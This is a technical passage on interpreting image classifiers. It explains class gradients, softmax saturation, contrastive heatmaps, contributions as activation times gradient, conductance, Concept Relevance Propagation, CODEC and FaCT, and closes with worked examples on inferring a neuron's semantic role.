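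Similar classes cause a more common problem. A neuron that responds to fur may support a hundred dog breeds almost equally, so it does little to tell one breed from another. Its logit gradient for each breed can still be large, even when its average weight over all the classes in the network is near zero. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) shows heatmaps for an image's three highest-scoring classes. When the classes are similar, such as dog breeds, the heatmaps for their logits look very similar, but those for their probabilities look rather different.

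Even unrelated classes can produce similar heatmaps. In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) tested layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a class score back through the network and divides it among the neurons that contributed to it. On AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, the heatmaps for an image's top three classes and for a random set of ten were almost identical. The paper attributes this to ReLUs and max pooling. The image determines which ReLUs output zero and which positions supply the maximum, so the same routes through the network are blocked for every class. For the same reason, a neuron whose routes to the output are all blocked has a gradient of zero for every class. To make the heatmaps more specific to a class, Gu and colleagues subtracted a heatmap for its opposite, such as "non-zebra" for "zebra".

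In *Why Not Other Classes?*, Wang and Wang (2022) argue that an explanation of one class misses what separates it from the others, since a feature can be important to several classes. According to *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* (Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge, 2025), Wang and Wang's method applies existing explanation methods to the output of the softmax rather than its input.

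In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Walter, Vreeken and Fischer (2025) identify the use of logits as a main reason heatmaps highlight irrelevant parts of an image. They propose computing heatmaps for several classes and comparing them to find the regions specific to one class. In *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, Setpal and Liu (2026) prove that one can add any pattern to the heatmaps of all classes without changing the probabilities. Their heatmaps combine activations with gradients. Subtracting one class's heatmap from another's removes the shared pattern.

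Setpal and Liu apply such differences to a dataset in which waterbirds appear on water and landbirds on land. A ResNet-50 trained on these photographs correctly classified 98 per cent of images with the usual backgrounds but only 41 per cent with the backgrounds swapped. Setpal and Liu use the differences during training to penalise reliance on the background.

For a single neuron, the equivalent is the difference gradient. In the car example, it is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 for car against truck and 2 − (−1) = 3 for car against bird. The neuron separates cars from birds well but does little to separate cars from trucks. These values are the same on both images, and adding a constant to all the neuron's weights doesn't change them.

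With a thousand classes, comparing every pair is impractical. Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *DiffGradCAM*, define three ways to combine the other classes into one quantity and subtract it from the logit of class c:

- The mean of their logits treats all the other classes alike. For car, the gradient of the difference is 2 − (1.5 − 1) ÷ 2 = 1.75.
- The largest of their logits picks out the strongest competitor. In both example images this is truck, so the gradient is 0.5.
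- The logarithm of the average of their exponentials gives more weight to likelier competitors. The gradient is 1.13 on the first image and 1.54 on the second.

The logarithmic version is especially useful because, apart from a constant, it equals the log-odds of the class, log(p_c ÷ (1 − p_c)). Multiplying its gradient by p_c × (1 − p_c) gives exactly the probability gradient. The logarithmic version's gradient therefore accounts for the competing classes without the factor that causes saturation. Piland and colleagues warn that this version can give noisy heatmaps when there are many classes with widely spread logits, and recommend the mean in that case.

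Cai instead adds the logit to the log-probability, which prevents the gradient from vanishing. In the example, the gradient of this sum for car is 2.02 on the first image and 2.93 on the second. In one photograph of a cat and a boxer dog, the logit version's heatmap for the cat also highlighted the dog, and the heatmap from the sum did not. But adding a constant to all of a neuron's weights still changes the result, because the sum includes the logit.

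Oh and Noh replace the softmax to explain a classifier. They copy the final layers and train the copy to make a separate yes-or-no decision for each class, so that the weights have a meaningful sign and size. In their tests, the heatmaps mostly improved. However, the copy's gradients show how the copy uses the neurons, and the original classifier may use them differently.

The right version of the gradient depends on the purpose. For the fur neuron, comparing two breeds correctly gives a gradient near zero, while comparing a breed with a car correctly gives a large one. A claim that a neuron supports a class should therefore specify the classes used for comparison.

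### One number for a whole channel

To compare convolutional neurons, researchers usually reduce the gradients at all positions of a map to one number.

Grad-CAM uses the mean. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. Compute the gradient of the class score with respect to each activation map.
2. Average each map's gradients over all positions to obtain one weight per channel.
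3. Add up the activation maps multiplied by their weights, and replace negative values with zero.

The second step gives the class gradient of a whole neuron. The third produces the heatmap.

Taking the mean gradient over a map loses no information when the network averages each channel immediately after this layer and feeds the result to a single final layer. As Cai notes, all positions in a map then have the same gradient. If a map has 7 × 7 cells and the averaged channel has a weight of 2 to the car logit, each cell has a gradient of 2 ÷ 49, or about 0.04. In earlier layers, or in networks that keep the positions separate, gradients with opposite signs can cancel out in the mean.

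Suppose a map has just two positions, with gradients of +1 and −1. Their mean is zero, although the network clearly uses the neuron. A norm avoids this cancellation. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared gradients, is √2 here, or about 1.41.

| Gradients at the two positions | Mean | Norm |
|---|---|---|
| +1 and +1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| +1 and −1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| −1 and −1 | −1 | 1.41 |

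But the norm is the same in all three cases, so it can't show whether the neuron supports the class or counts against it. The mean is proportional to the effect of raising the activation equally in every cell, while the norm gives the largest effect that small changes of a fixed total size can have. Real images might never produce the pattern of changes that has this largest effect. The norm also grows with the number of cells, which complicates comparisons between layers. If all cells have the same gradient, a map with four times as many cells has twice the norm.

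Discarding the gradient's sign can hide whether a feature counts for or against a class. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) shows that a network can use the absence of a feature as evidence. For example, its score for "Irish setter" may rise when it detects a setter's snout and fall when it detects another breed's snout. A ranking by size alone would put both detectors near the top without distinguishing them. Hesse and colleagues also recommend computing explanations for a class on images of other classes, because photographs of setters rarely contain the features that count against setters. An average over the images of one class can therefore miss these effects even if it keeps the sign.

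### Prediction gradients in a face-recognition network

Lo, Cohen and Ding (2015), in *Prediction Gradients for Feature Extraction and Analysis from Convolutional Neural Networks*, made an early attempt to rank neurons by class gradients and test the ranking. They define the prediction gradient as the derivatives of all the network's outputs with respect to one unit, on one image. They average the prediction gradient over all images of a class to get the class gradient. For each convolutional neuron, they take the Frobenius norm over its map to get a single number, which they call the convolutional gradient.

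The researchers deliberately kept the network small. Its three convolutional layers have 5, 8 and 10 feature maps, or 23 neurons in total, with 5 × 5 filters and 2 × 2 max pooling, followed by a hidden layer of 20 units. The network uses the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which maps every value into the range from −1 to 1, instead of ReLUs. The researchers trained it for 250 epochs on three quarters of the Yale face database, which has 165 photographs of 15 people under 11 conditions, such as different lighting and facial expressions. The reported error rate of 4.88 per cent matches two mistakes among the 41 photographs left for testing.

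Lo and colleagues first looked at three photographs of each of three people and found that the neurons with the highest gradients were similar across photographs of the same person. They took this to justify averaging, though the sample is small for judging how stable gradients are within a class. They then ranked the neurons for five people, identified by number. The table lists the top and bottom neurons for each person.

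| Person | Strongest neuron | Gradient | Weakest neuron | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Layer 1, map 5 | 0.25153 | Layer 3, map 2 | 0.03227 |
| 12 | Layer 1, map 5 | 0.08089 | Layer 3, map 6 | 0.01925 |
| 7 | Layer 1, map 5 | 0.02247 | Layer 3, map 6 | 0.00728 |
| 10 | Layer 3, map 1 | 0.00369 | Layer 3, map 6 | 0.00071 |
| 14 | Layer 3, map 5 | 0.00202 | Layer 3, map 2 | 0.00025 |

The rankings overlap considerably. Maps 2 and 6 of the third layer are the two weakest neurons for all five people, and map 5 of the first layer is among the two strongest for four of them. But some neurons matter more for some people than for others. Map 5 of the third layer ranks first for person 14 but is among the eight weakest for person 12.

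The gradients also differ greatly between people. The largest gradient for person 15 is about 125 times the largest for person 14, and even the smallest for person 15 is 16 times the largest for person 14. For each person, however, the largest gradient is only three to eight times the smallest.

Softmax saturation could produce this pattern, because it shrinks the gradients of all neurons on an image by the same factor. If the outputs were softmax probabilities, typical values of 0.85 for person 15 and 0.999 for person 14 would be enough to explain a difference of this size. Lo and colleagues don't report the probabilities, so this is an inference. The tanh units could also contribute, because their output hardly changes once it is close to −1 or 1. Repeating the measurement with logits would help separate the two explanations. Until then, the numbers are not evidence that the network relies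 more on its neurons for person 15 than for person 14.

To test the rankings, the researchers set the outputs of the ten strongest neurons for each person to zero, one after another, without restoring the earlier ones. They measured the error on photographs of that person and on all photographs. They then did the same with the 20 weakest neurons.

Removing one or two of the strongest neurons had little effect, but removing three or more raised the error sharply. The network failed to recognise person 12 after losing four neurons, and person 10 only after losing eight. Removing all ten brought the overall error close to 100 per cent, whichever person's ranking the researchers used. Random guessing among 15 people would give an error of 93 per cent.

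Removing the ten weakest neurons left the overall error below 25 per cent, and for many of the rankings it was still below 50 per cent after 15 were removed. The error did not always rise steadily. For person 12, it jumped after the seven weakest neurons were removed, then fell after two more removals. Lo and colleagues suggest that some weak neurons, or groups of them, harm the network's performance. Their norm can't identify such neurons because it discards the sign of the gradient.

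The results support using the gradient as a rough guide to which neurons the network needs, but they are weaker evidence that the gradient finds the neurons needed for a particular person. When the researchers removed the strongest neurons for person 7, the network began to misclassify other people first. Lo and Ding (2015), in *Understanding Deep Networks with Gradients*, report the same experiment and conclude that strong neurons are useful across classes. They also estimate that removing three strong neurons does as much damage as removing the weaker half of the neurons. Neither study removed neurons in random order, which would have shown how much of the damage came from choosing neurons by gradient.

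The removal tests used all 165 photographs, most of which were in the network's training set. The error rates therefore mainly describe its performance on training images, and could differ on new ones.

Setting a tanh unit to zero moves its output to the middle of its range rather than switching the unit off. A neuron with an output of −0.9 across most of an image therefore changes a lot when set to zero, while one with an output near zero hardly changes. The effect of removing a neuron depends on the size of this change as well as on the gradient, but Lo and colleagues ranked their neurons by the gradient alone.

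## Contribution: combining a neuron's activation with its gradient

The class gradient measures a neuron's sensitivity, which is how fast the class score changes with a small change in the neuron's activation. It does not measure how active the neuron is. A neuron's contribution is the share of the class score that its activation accounts for on a given image.

Suppose two neurons feed the car logit directly, a wheel neuron with a weight of 2 and a windscreen neuron with a weight of 0.5. In a photograph of a car in tall grass, the grass hides the wheels, so the wheel neuron has an activation of 0, while the windscreen neuron has an activation of 6. The gradients equal the weights, so the logit is four times as sensitive to the wheel neuron. But the windscreen neuron adds 3 to the logit, while the wheel neuron adds nothing and could be switched off without changing the logit.

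The inactive wheel neuron's gradient shows that a visible wheel would raise the car score, but it doesn't explain the score this photograph received. Hegazy, in *Deep Learning Interpretability*, makes the same distinction for pixels and calls the two quantities sensitivity and attribution. Even predictions from the gradient need care, because if the input to the neuron's ReLU is −5, a small change to the photograph will leave the neuron inactive, however large the gradient with respect to its output.

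### Activation times gradient

The simplest measure of contribution multiplies the two measurements. Let F(z) be the class score when the neuron's activation is z and the other neurons in its layer stay as the image made them. If the present activation is a, a straight line with the present slope F′(a) gives an estimate of the score with the neuron switched off:

F(0) ≈ F(a) − a × F′(a)

Rearranging gives

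F(a) − F(0) ≈ a × F′(a)

The left side is the score lost when the neuron goes to zero, and the right side is its activation times its gradient. This is a first-order estimate, so it uses the slope at one point and ignores the function's curvature.

For a convolutional neuron, one multiplies the activation by the gradient at each position and adds up the products. Averaging each over the map before multiplying can give a different answer. If a map has two positions with activations of 3 and 0 and gradients of +1 and −1, the mean gradient is zero, so the product of the means is also zero. The sum of the products is 3, because the neuron fired only where its activation raises the class score.

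The product also has a sign, which an activation after a ReLU lacks. In *How Important Is a Neuron?*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) object to ranking neurons by activation alone because a strongly active neuron may be lowering the class score.

The estimate is exact if the score follows a straight line between zero and the present activation, as it does for neurons that feed the logits directly. In earlier layers it can be too high, as it was at a = 2 for the neuron that feeds ReLU(2a − 1), where the product is 6 but the logit falls by only 4.5. Dhamdhere and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which a later neuron outputs ReLU(a − 1). At a = 1.01 the output is 0.01 and the product is 1.01, about a hundred times too large. (They print an activation just below 1, but the argument needs one just above.)

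### Redundant neurons

The product can also be far too low. Suppose two neurons both respond to wheels, and part of the car score depends on their activations a1 and a2 through

z = 1 − ReLU(1 − a1 − a2)

This part of the score rises with the sum of the two activations until the sum reaches 1, and then stays at 1.

| a1 | a2 | z |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
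| 0 | 0 | 0 |

When both activations are 1, the expression inside the ReLU is −1. A small change in either activation leaves it negative, so both gradients are zero and so are both products. Removing one neuron also has no effect, because the other keeps z at 1. Removing both lowers z from 1 to 0. This part of the score depends entirely on the pair, but neither gradients nor removing one neuron at a time would show this.

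Dhamdhere and colleagues illustrate the same problem, which they call saturation, with a single neuron. If the neuron's activation is a and the output is z = min(a, 1), the gradient at a = 2 is zero, although z depends entirely on the neuron. (The paper prints "max" where the example needs "min".) Removing the neuron does reveal its importance here, because z falls to 0. With two redundant neurons, one would have to test neurons in pairs, and a layer of 512 neurons has 130,816 pairs.

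### Integrating along a path

The gradients in the redundancy example are zero only at the end point. At lower activations they are positive, so one can add them up on the way from zero to the present values. Let both activations rise together, a1 = a2 = t, with t going from 0 to 1. While t is below 0.5, the expression inside the ReLU is 1 − 2t, which is positive, and the gradient with respect to each neuron is 1. Above 0.5, both gradients are 0. The contribution of the first neuron is therefore

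∫ ∂z/∂a1 dt = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

and the second neuron's contribution is the same. Together they account for the whole score of 1.

Each neuron's contribution of 0.5 is its share of their joint effect. It does not predict the effect of removing either neuron, which is 0 if the other stays and 1 if the other has already been removed. Averaging that effect over both orders of removal also gives 0.5, but the two calculations can give different results in less symmetrical cases. The shares also depend on the path. If a1 rises from 0 to 1 before a2 starts to rise, the first neuron's contribution is 1 and the second's is 0.

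Integrated gradients is a method that applies this idea to pixels. It starts from a baseline image x′, often a black one, and changes it in small steps into the photograph x. At each step it computes the gradient of the class score F with respect to every pixel. Each pixel then receives

attribution of pixel i = (x_i − x′_i) × average of ∂F/∂x_i along the path

The attributions of all pixels add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness.

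Dhamdhere and colleagues extended the method to hidden neurons. As the image changes from black to the photograph, each neuron's activation a changes with it. The neuron's conductance is the sum of these small changes, each multiplied by the class gradient at that point:

conductance = ∫ (∂F/∂a) × (da/dα) dα

where α runs from 0 for the baseline to 1 for the photograph. For the neuron that feeds ReLU(2a − 1), the gradient is 0 until a reaches 0.5 and 3 from there to 2. If its activation is 0 on the black image, its conductance is 3 × 1.5 = 4.5, which is exactly what the logit loses when the neuron goes to zero.

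The original definition of conductance computes da/dα by summing the effects of all the pixels on the neuron, which is slow. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) shows that conductance equals integrated gradients taken directly on the hidden neurons along the path their activations follow. In practice, one can run the network at each step, measure how much each activation has changed since the previous step, and multiply that change by the gradient from a single backward pass.

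Conductance is complete for every layer, meaning that the conductances of a layer's neurons add up to the difference between the scores of the photograph and the baseline. A related measure, internal influence, averages the gradients along the path without multiplying them by the change in activation, so it lacks this property.

Completeness fixes the sum of the contributions but not how it is divided among the neurons. In the redundancy example, suppose the first neuron reaches an activation of 1 while the image is still dim and the second neuron is still at 0. The first then gets a conductance of 1 and the second gets 0, although they are interchangeable on the photograph at full brightness. Scaling the activations in a straight line, instead of the image, would give each neuron 0.5. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution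 Decomposition*, describe both options and see an advantage in the path through image space, because it also divides each neuron's contribution among the pixels.

Dhamdhere and colleagues applied conductance to GoogLeNet and found that 5 to 10 of the 5,484 neurons they considered were enough to account for each image's classification. Some of these neurons were important for several classes, including one that responded to glare and one that responded to red regions.

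They also tested whether the neurons with the highest conductance for a class help recognise it. They used four groups of five ImageNet classes, one of dog breeds, one of water vessels and two chosen at random. For each group, they ranked the neurons on about 30 training images per class, kept only the top few and trained a small classifier on them. The table gives the classifier's accuracy over all four groups, where random guessing would score 20%.

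| Neurons kept | Ranked by activation | Ranked by activation × gradient | Ranked by conductance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 46.5 | 56.9 | 68.9 |
| 10 | 48.5 | 76.0 | 81.6 |
| 15 | 55.8 | 79.7 | 86.0 |
| 20 | 60.5 | 84.4 | 87.8 |

Both measures of contribution clearly beat activation. Conductance does much better than the simple product with five neurons, but only slightly better with 20, by about 14 of roughly 400 test images. But a new classifier may use the neurons differently from GoogLeNet, so the test is better evidence of which neurons carry information about a class than of which ones GoogLeNet relies on. When the researchers removed neurons one at a time from GoogLeNet itself, the simple product matched the effects more closely than conductance did.

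### What the baseline assumes

A contribution is always relative to some alternative state of the neuron. Activation times gradient uses zero, but one can replace it with another baseline a′:

contribution ≈ (a − a′) × gradient

The choice of baseline can change the sign of a neuron's contribution. Suppose a neuron has an average activation of 4 over many images, and an activation of 3 and a gradient of 2 on one photograph. Relative to zero, it contributes 3 × 2 = 6 to the class score. Relative to its average, it contributes (3 − 4) × 2 = −2. Both are correct, because the photograph scores higher than it would if the neuron's activation were zero, but lower than it would if the activation were average.

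Zero is a sensible baseline for a neuron that is inactive unless its concept is present. It is less suitable for a neuron that is always active, because no ordinary image would reduce its activation to zero. Setting a whole layer to zero may also give the later layers inputs that never occurred in training.

A black image avoids that last problem, since its activations come from an image. But using it as the baseline equates darkness with the absence of information. A black pixel in the photograph equals the baseline and so gets an attribution of zero, even if it belongs to a tyre that the network recognises. A neuron can also wrongly get zero. Suppose it responds to dark surfaces and has an activation of 3 on both the black image and a photograph of a black car. If its gradient is 2 all along the path, the changes in its activation cancel out and its conductance is zero, even though switching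 it off would lower the car logit by 6.

### Concept Relevance Propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, the method that Gu and colleagues tested, divides the logit into shares, called relevance, without using a path. Under the basic rule, each later cell j divides its relevance R_j among its inputs in proportion to what they supplied:

relevance passed from i to j's input i = (a_i × w_ij ÷ z_j) × R_j

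Here a_i is the activation of the earlier cell i, w_ij is the weight from i to the later cell j, and z_j is the total input to j. If a later cell has a relevance of 9 and receives 4 from one input and 2 from the other, the first input gets a relevance of 6 and the second gets 3. A neuron's relevance is the sum of the relevances of all the cells in its map.

An ordinary heatmap merges the relevance that arrives through all the neurons. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, keep the routes apart. Their method, Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), has four steps:

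1. Run the image through the network and store the activations.
2. Start the backward pass from the logit of one class, with every other logit set to zero.
3. At a chosen layer, keep the relevance of the selected channels and set that of all the others to zero.
4. Continue the backward pass to the pixels.

The result is a heatmap of the relevance for, say, "dog" that passes through a fur channel. If two channels in the same layer are selected, the heatmap includes relevance that passes through either of them, but if they are in different layers, it includes only relevance that passes through both. The heatmap's total equals the selected channels' relevance, provided the propagation rules lose none of it. In one photograph of a dog, the fur channel contributed more than the eye channel, although the ordinary heatmap seemed to show the opposite. The eye pixels looked brighter because the eye's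 relevance fell on only a few pixels, while the fur's was spread over a large area.

Under the basic rule, relevance equals activation times gradient in a network of ReLU layers. This is true at the output, where the logit's relevance is its own value and its gradient with respect to itself is 1. If it is true for a later layer, then R_j = a_j × g_j, where g_j is the gradient of the logit with respect to a_j. When cell j is active, the ReLU leaves its input z_j unchanged, so a_j = z_j and R_j ÷ z_j = g_j. Cell i in the layer before therefore receives a_i × w_ij × g_j from each active cell j. Inactive cells pass back neither relevance nor gradient, so the sum of w_ij × g_j over the active cells is the gradient that backpropagation computes for cell i. R_i is then cell i's activation times its gradient, and the same step extends the equality to every earlier layer.

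With a nonzero bias, the equality holds only if z_j includes the bias, but then the bias takes part of the relevance and the neurons' shares no longer add up to the logit. Leaving the bias out makes the shares add up but breaks the equality. The basic rule has the same blind spot for redundant neurons. In the example with a1 = a2 = 1, the later ReLU outputs zero, so neither neuron receives any relevance through it.

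Achtibat and colleagues use different rules for different parts of the network in their experiments, so their figures are not simply activation times gradient. Combining rules this way makes heatmaps less noisy, but as Hegazy notes, people choose the combinations by trial and error, and there is no agreed standard for which result is correct.

### Images that activate a neuron and images that use it

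Contributions can also guide the choice of images that illustrate a neuron. The usual choice is the images with the highest activation. Achtibat and colleagues instead propose the images on which the neuron has the highest relevance for the class, and call this Relevance Maximization.

Activation and relevance can suggest different labels for the same filter. Filter 350 in the twelfth convolutional layer of a VGG-16 network responds most strongly to brightly coloured vehicles and to fruit and vegetables with coarse patterns. Eight of the ten classes with the highest average activation are vehicles, and the other two are bananas and artichokes. The three classes with the highest relevance are "alligator", "limousine" and "crocodile", so the filter seems to matter most for grey, coarsely textured surfaces such as reptile skin.

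The researchers compared the top image from each list. On an alligator photograph, the filter had 5.1 per cent of the layer's total absolute relevance, the second-highest share of any filter. On an ambulance photograph, which activated it most strongly, it had 0.8 per cent and ranked 27th. They conclude that it made no significant contribution to the ambulance prediction. However, it still had more relevance than most of the layer's 512 filters, and an equal share would be about 0.2 per cent.

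The activations of another filter, in a VGG-16 network with batch normalisation, suggested that it detected thin white lines, such as whiskers and spider webs. When images were ranked by relevance instead, the top ones mostly showed written characters, many of them watermarks. The filter supported classes such as "safe", "whistle" and "can opener". It also helped with genuine lines, including a puma's whiskers, so removing it to stop the network relying on watermarks could make it worse at recognising other classes.

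Filters with similar activations can contribute to a class in opposite ways. Four filters in the same kind of network all responded to buttons and keys. On an image of a remote control, the two for round buttons had positive relevance for the correct class, and one for keyboard keys had negative relevance. On an image of a laptop, the signs were nearly reversed. Someone labeling these filters by selectivity scores might call them all "button" and miss that the network uses them to tell remote controls from laptops.

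Activation alone is a poor guide to contribution. In an intermediate layer of a ResNet, average activation and average relevance had a correlation of only 0.111 across the cells of one channel. For a single strongly active cell, the correlation across images was 0.547. Some correlation is expected because an inactive cell has no relevance.

Achtibat and colleagues also tested whether people could use their explanations. They trained two classifiers, one of which had learned to rely on a black border around the image, and asked participants whether the border had affected a prediction. A separate group of 25 people tested each explanation method. With CRP, participants recognised 89 per cent of the cases in which the border mattered and 73 per cent of those in which it didn't. Grad-CAM came second with 75 and 53 per cent, and guessing would give 50. Participants still rated CRP the least clear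 of the methods.

### Decomposing contributions with CODEC

CRP examines one prediction at a time, while CODEC (contribution decomposition) searches for groups of neurons that contribute together across many images. Melander and colleagues applied it mainly to a ResNet-50, using the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet.

For each image, they took the highest logit as the class score and computed every neuron's contribution using integrated gradients with ten steps. They summed over positions to get one number per neuron, then put each layer's results in a table with a row for each neuron and a column for each image.

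They then trained a sparse autoencoder on this table. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a collection of patterns and reconstructs each input by adding up a few of them. Here, each pattern is a weighted set of neurons, which Melander and colleagues call a mode. The standard version could learn three times as many modes as the layer had neurons. The modes reproduced the contributions well, capturing 85 per cent of the variance on average (R² = 0.85). A separate autoencoder trained on activations did about equally well (R² = 0.84).

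Contributions were sparser than activations in every layer the researchers examined, so a small number of neurons accounted for more of the total. They became even sparser towards the output, and also more varied, in that describing the average contributions for all the classes took more independent patterns.

Neurons in early layers that made large positive contributions at some positions tended to make large negative ones at others. This link weakened in later layers, where neurons contributed more consistently in one direction. Melander and colleagues suggest that early neurons need both signs to cancel out the strong similarities between neighbouring parts of an image, but they did not test this explanation. Summing a neuron's contributions over positions can mislead in early layers, because large effects of opposite sign may add up to nearly zero.

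In the middle layers, contribution modes matched individual ImageNet classes more closely than activation modes did. The autoencoder received no class labels, but contributions use the gradient of the highest logit, so they depend on which class the network predicted. Activations do not depend on a chosen logit, so some of the closer match may come from that choice rather than from how the network is organised.

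The researchers also used the modes to control the network. To disable the class "black widow", they removed 2 per cent of a layer's neurons from the two modes that best matched the class. Accuracy fell sharply on black widows but barely fell on other classes. Keeping only the neurons from such a mode could preserve the chosen class and disable most others. Across randomly chosen classes, contribution modes worked better than activation modes for both disabling and preserving a class, and results improved markedly between the sixth and seventh blocks of the network. Comparing the modes with a ranking of neurons by their average contribution to the class would be a harder test, and would show how much the autoencoder adds.

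The difference between responding and contributing is clearer in ViT-B, a vision transformer. Activation modes matched the classes better than contribution modes, but removing neurons from contribution modes caused damage more specific to the intended class. In the deeper half of the network, removing features identified by activation modes harmed other classes more than the intended one. The effects were weaker overall than in ResNet-50, but architecture may not be the only reason, because the experiments used a logit as the class score for ResNet-50 and a probability for the transformer.

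CODEC has several limits as a way to describe single neurons. A mode is a group of neurons, and knowing which class it matches does not reveal what concept any one of them detects. To look for such concepts, Melander and colleagues traced the contributions back to the pixels. In two modes linked to violins, the maps highlighted features such as shiny wood and hands, which also appeared in images of other classes. Interpreting these maps still depends on a person's judgement.

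The modes also cover only positive contributions, so they miss neurons that count against a class, like those Hesse and colleagues describe. The standard target is a single logit, which includes support that a neuron gives equally to competing classes. The researchers also tried the difference between the two highest logits and found similar sparsity, but similar sparsity does not establish that the same neurons contribute.

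Computing time is a smaller obstacle. On one graphics processor, integrated gradients took about 4.1 hours for all 50,000 images and 16 layers, while a version of activation times gradient took 1.3 hours.

### A model whose contributions add up

The methods above explain a network after training. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) instead builds a classifier whose concept contributions add up exactly to each logit.

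Two changes make this possible. The first is to replace ordinary layers with B-cos layers, which have no biases. A B-cos layer scales each weighted sum according to how closely the input and the weights point in the same direction. For any particular image, a stack of such layers therefore acts as a single weighted sum of its inputs, with weights that depend on the image. The second change is to place a sparse autoencoder inside the network, so that the later layers receive only what the autoencoder reconstructs. Every logit is then a sum over the autoencoder's features:

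logit of class c = sum of (weight for this image × feature activation) over all features and positions

The concepts in FaCT are learned features, which need not correspond to single channels. For a school bus, a feature for the colour yellow accounted for 4.3 per cent of the logit. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues report that FaCT remains competitive on ImageNet, but it is a new model, so its concept contributions can't explain an existing classifier.

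An exact sum also doesn't guarantee that removing a concept lowers the logit by its contribution, because the weights can change when the activations do. For example, if the output is ReLU(a1 − a2), without a bias, and a1 = 3 and a2 = 2, the contributions are 3 and −2, which add up to the output of 1. Removing the first neuron makes the ReLU's input negative, so the output falls to 0, a drop of only 1 even though the neuron's contribution was 3.

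## Assigning a semantic role from activations and gradients together

Assigning a semantic role to a neuron means claiming that it detects a concept and that the network uses it for or against a class. Activations are evidence about the first claim, and class gradients are evidence about the second. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) makes a similar distinction for networks that process sequences, but uses class-specific relevance scores instead of gradients. Inferring a role from both measurements depends on several premises, and a neuron can appear to satisfy all of them even when its concept label is wrong.

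### The premises of the inference

For a neuron, a concept K and a class c, the argument runs as follows:

1. The neuron responds to K.
2. The neuron's class gradient for c is positive on images of class c.
3. The gradient is also positive on the images, and at the positions, where K is what activates the neuron.
4. Therefore the network uses K as evidence for c.

The reasoning behind it is the chain rule. If adding K to an image raises the neuron's activation by Δa, the class score changes through this neuron by about

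Δa × class gradient

The first factor comes from selectivity tests and the second from backpropagation. Their product is meaningful only if both factors are computed on the same images, as step 3 requires.

Suppose a neuron responds to both stripes and printed text. On photographs of books, the text activates it, and the gradient of the book logit with respect to the neuron is 2. On photographs of striped shirts, the stripes activate it, but the gradient is 0 because inactive ReLUs in later layers block every path from the neuron to the book logit. Stripes therefore don't count as evidence for books, even though the neuron responds to stripes and has a positive gradient on books. A researcher who measured selectivity on one set of images and gradients on another would miss this.

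The conclusion also covers only K's effect on the score for c through this neuron. K may activate other neurons, and some of them may lower the score by more than this one raises it.

According to *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a common criterion for the first premise is that a neuron represents a concept if its activation can successfully classify that concept. Whether a neuron meets this criterion depends on the test images.

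### A grass detector in a sheep classifier

Consider a classifier of farm animals whose training photographs show every sheep on grass and every other animal indoors. One neuron in its last hidden layer detects grass, with an activation of 5 when grass is present and 0 otherwise. Another detects wool. The grass neuron has a weight of 2 to the sheep logit, and the wool neuron has a weight of 1.

A researcher probes the grass neuron with 100 photographs of sheep and 900 of other animals from the same collection. Every sheep photograph activates it more strongly than any of the 900 others, so the label "sheep" has an AUC of 1. So does "grass", because the two concepts occur in the same images. If 20 of the 900 other photographs also showed grass, the AUC for "sheep" would still be 0.989. A researcher whose list of concepts lacked "grass" would have no reason to doubt the label "sheep".

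The gradient doesn't help, because it is 2 on every image, including those on which the neuron is active. With K = sheep, the premises all seem to be true, and the researcher concludes that the network recognises sheep by their bodies.

Photographs that separate the two concepts expose the mistake:

| Image | Activation expected under the label "sheep" | Actual activation | Activation of wool neuron | Sheep logit |
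|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheep on grass | High | 5 | 4 | 14 |
| Sheep in a barn | High | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Empty meadow | Low | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Horse on grass | Low | 5 | 0 | 10 |

The neuron doesn't activate for the sheep in the barn but does for the empty meadow, so a sheep is neither sufficient nor necessary to activate it. The meadow also has a higher sheep logit than the sheep in the barn.

These images still don't prove that "grass" is the right label, since meadows are also green, outdoors and finely textured. Images of dry yellow grass, a green carpet and a forest would help rule out these alternatives. Editing a photograph to put the sheep on gravel is a cleaner test than finding a new photograph, because the lighting and the animal stay the same.

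The empty meadow is also useful for measuring the gradient. Suppose the two neurons affect the sheep logit only through a later neuron, ReLU(grass + wool − 6). For a sheep on grass, the expression inside the ReLU is 3, so the grass neuron has a positive gradient. For the empty meadow, the expression is −1, so the gradient is 0. In this network, grass strengthens the evidence for a sheep that is already visible but is not evidence for one by itself. A researcher who measured gradients only on photographs like the sheep on grass would find a positive gradient for the grass neuron in both this network and the previous one. For the sheep in the barn or the empty meadow, the gradient is 0 in this network and 2 in the previous one, so the researcher could use either photograph to tell the networks apart.

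Real classifiers rely on backgrounds. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi, 2026) cites a model that identified plant diseases from eight background pixels with 49 per cent accuracy, compared with 2.6 per cent by chance. It also cites a study in which models classified patches made up mostly of background with above-chance accuracy on six of eight agricultural datasets.

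In their own experiment, they tested which neurons respond to measurable properties of such patches, including edges and texture. The association held up on new images for 27.4 per cent of 48,013 neuron-property pairs. This share did not rise with the classifiers' dependence on background, though five datasets are too few to establish a trend. The share was highest, at 40.5 per cent, for a sugarcane dataset with moderate dependence, and lowest, at 19.2 per cent, for a cassava dataset with high dependence.

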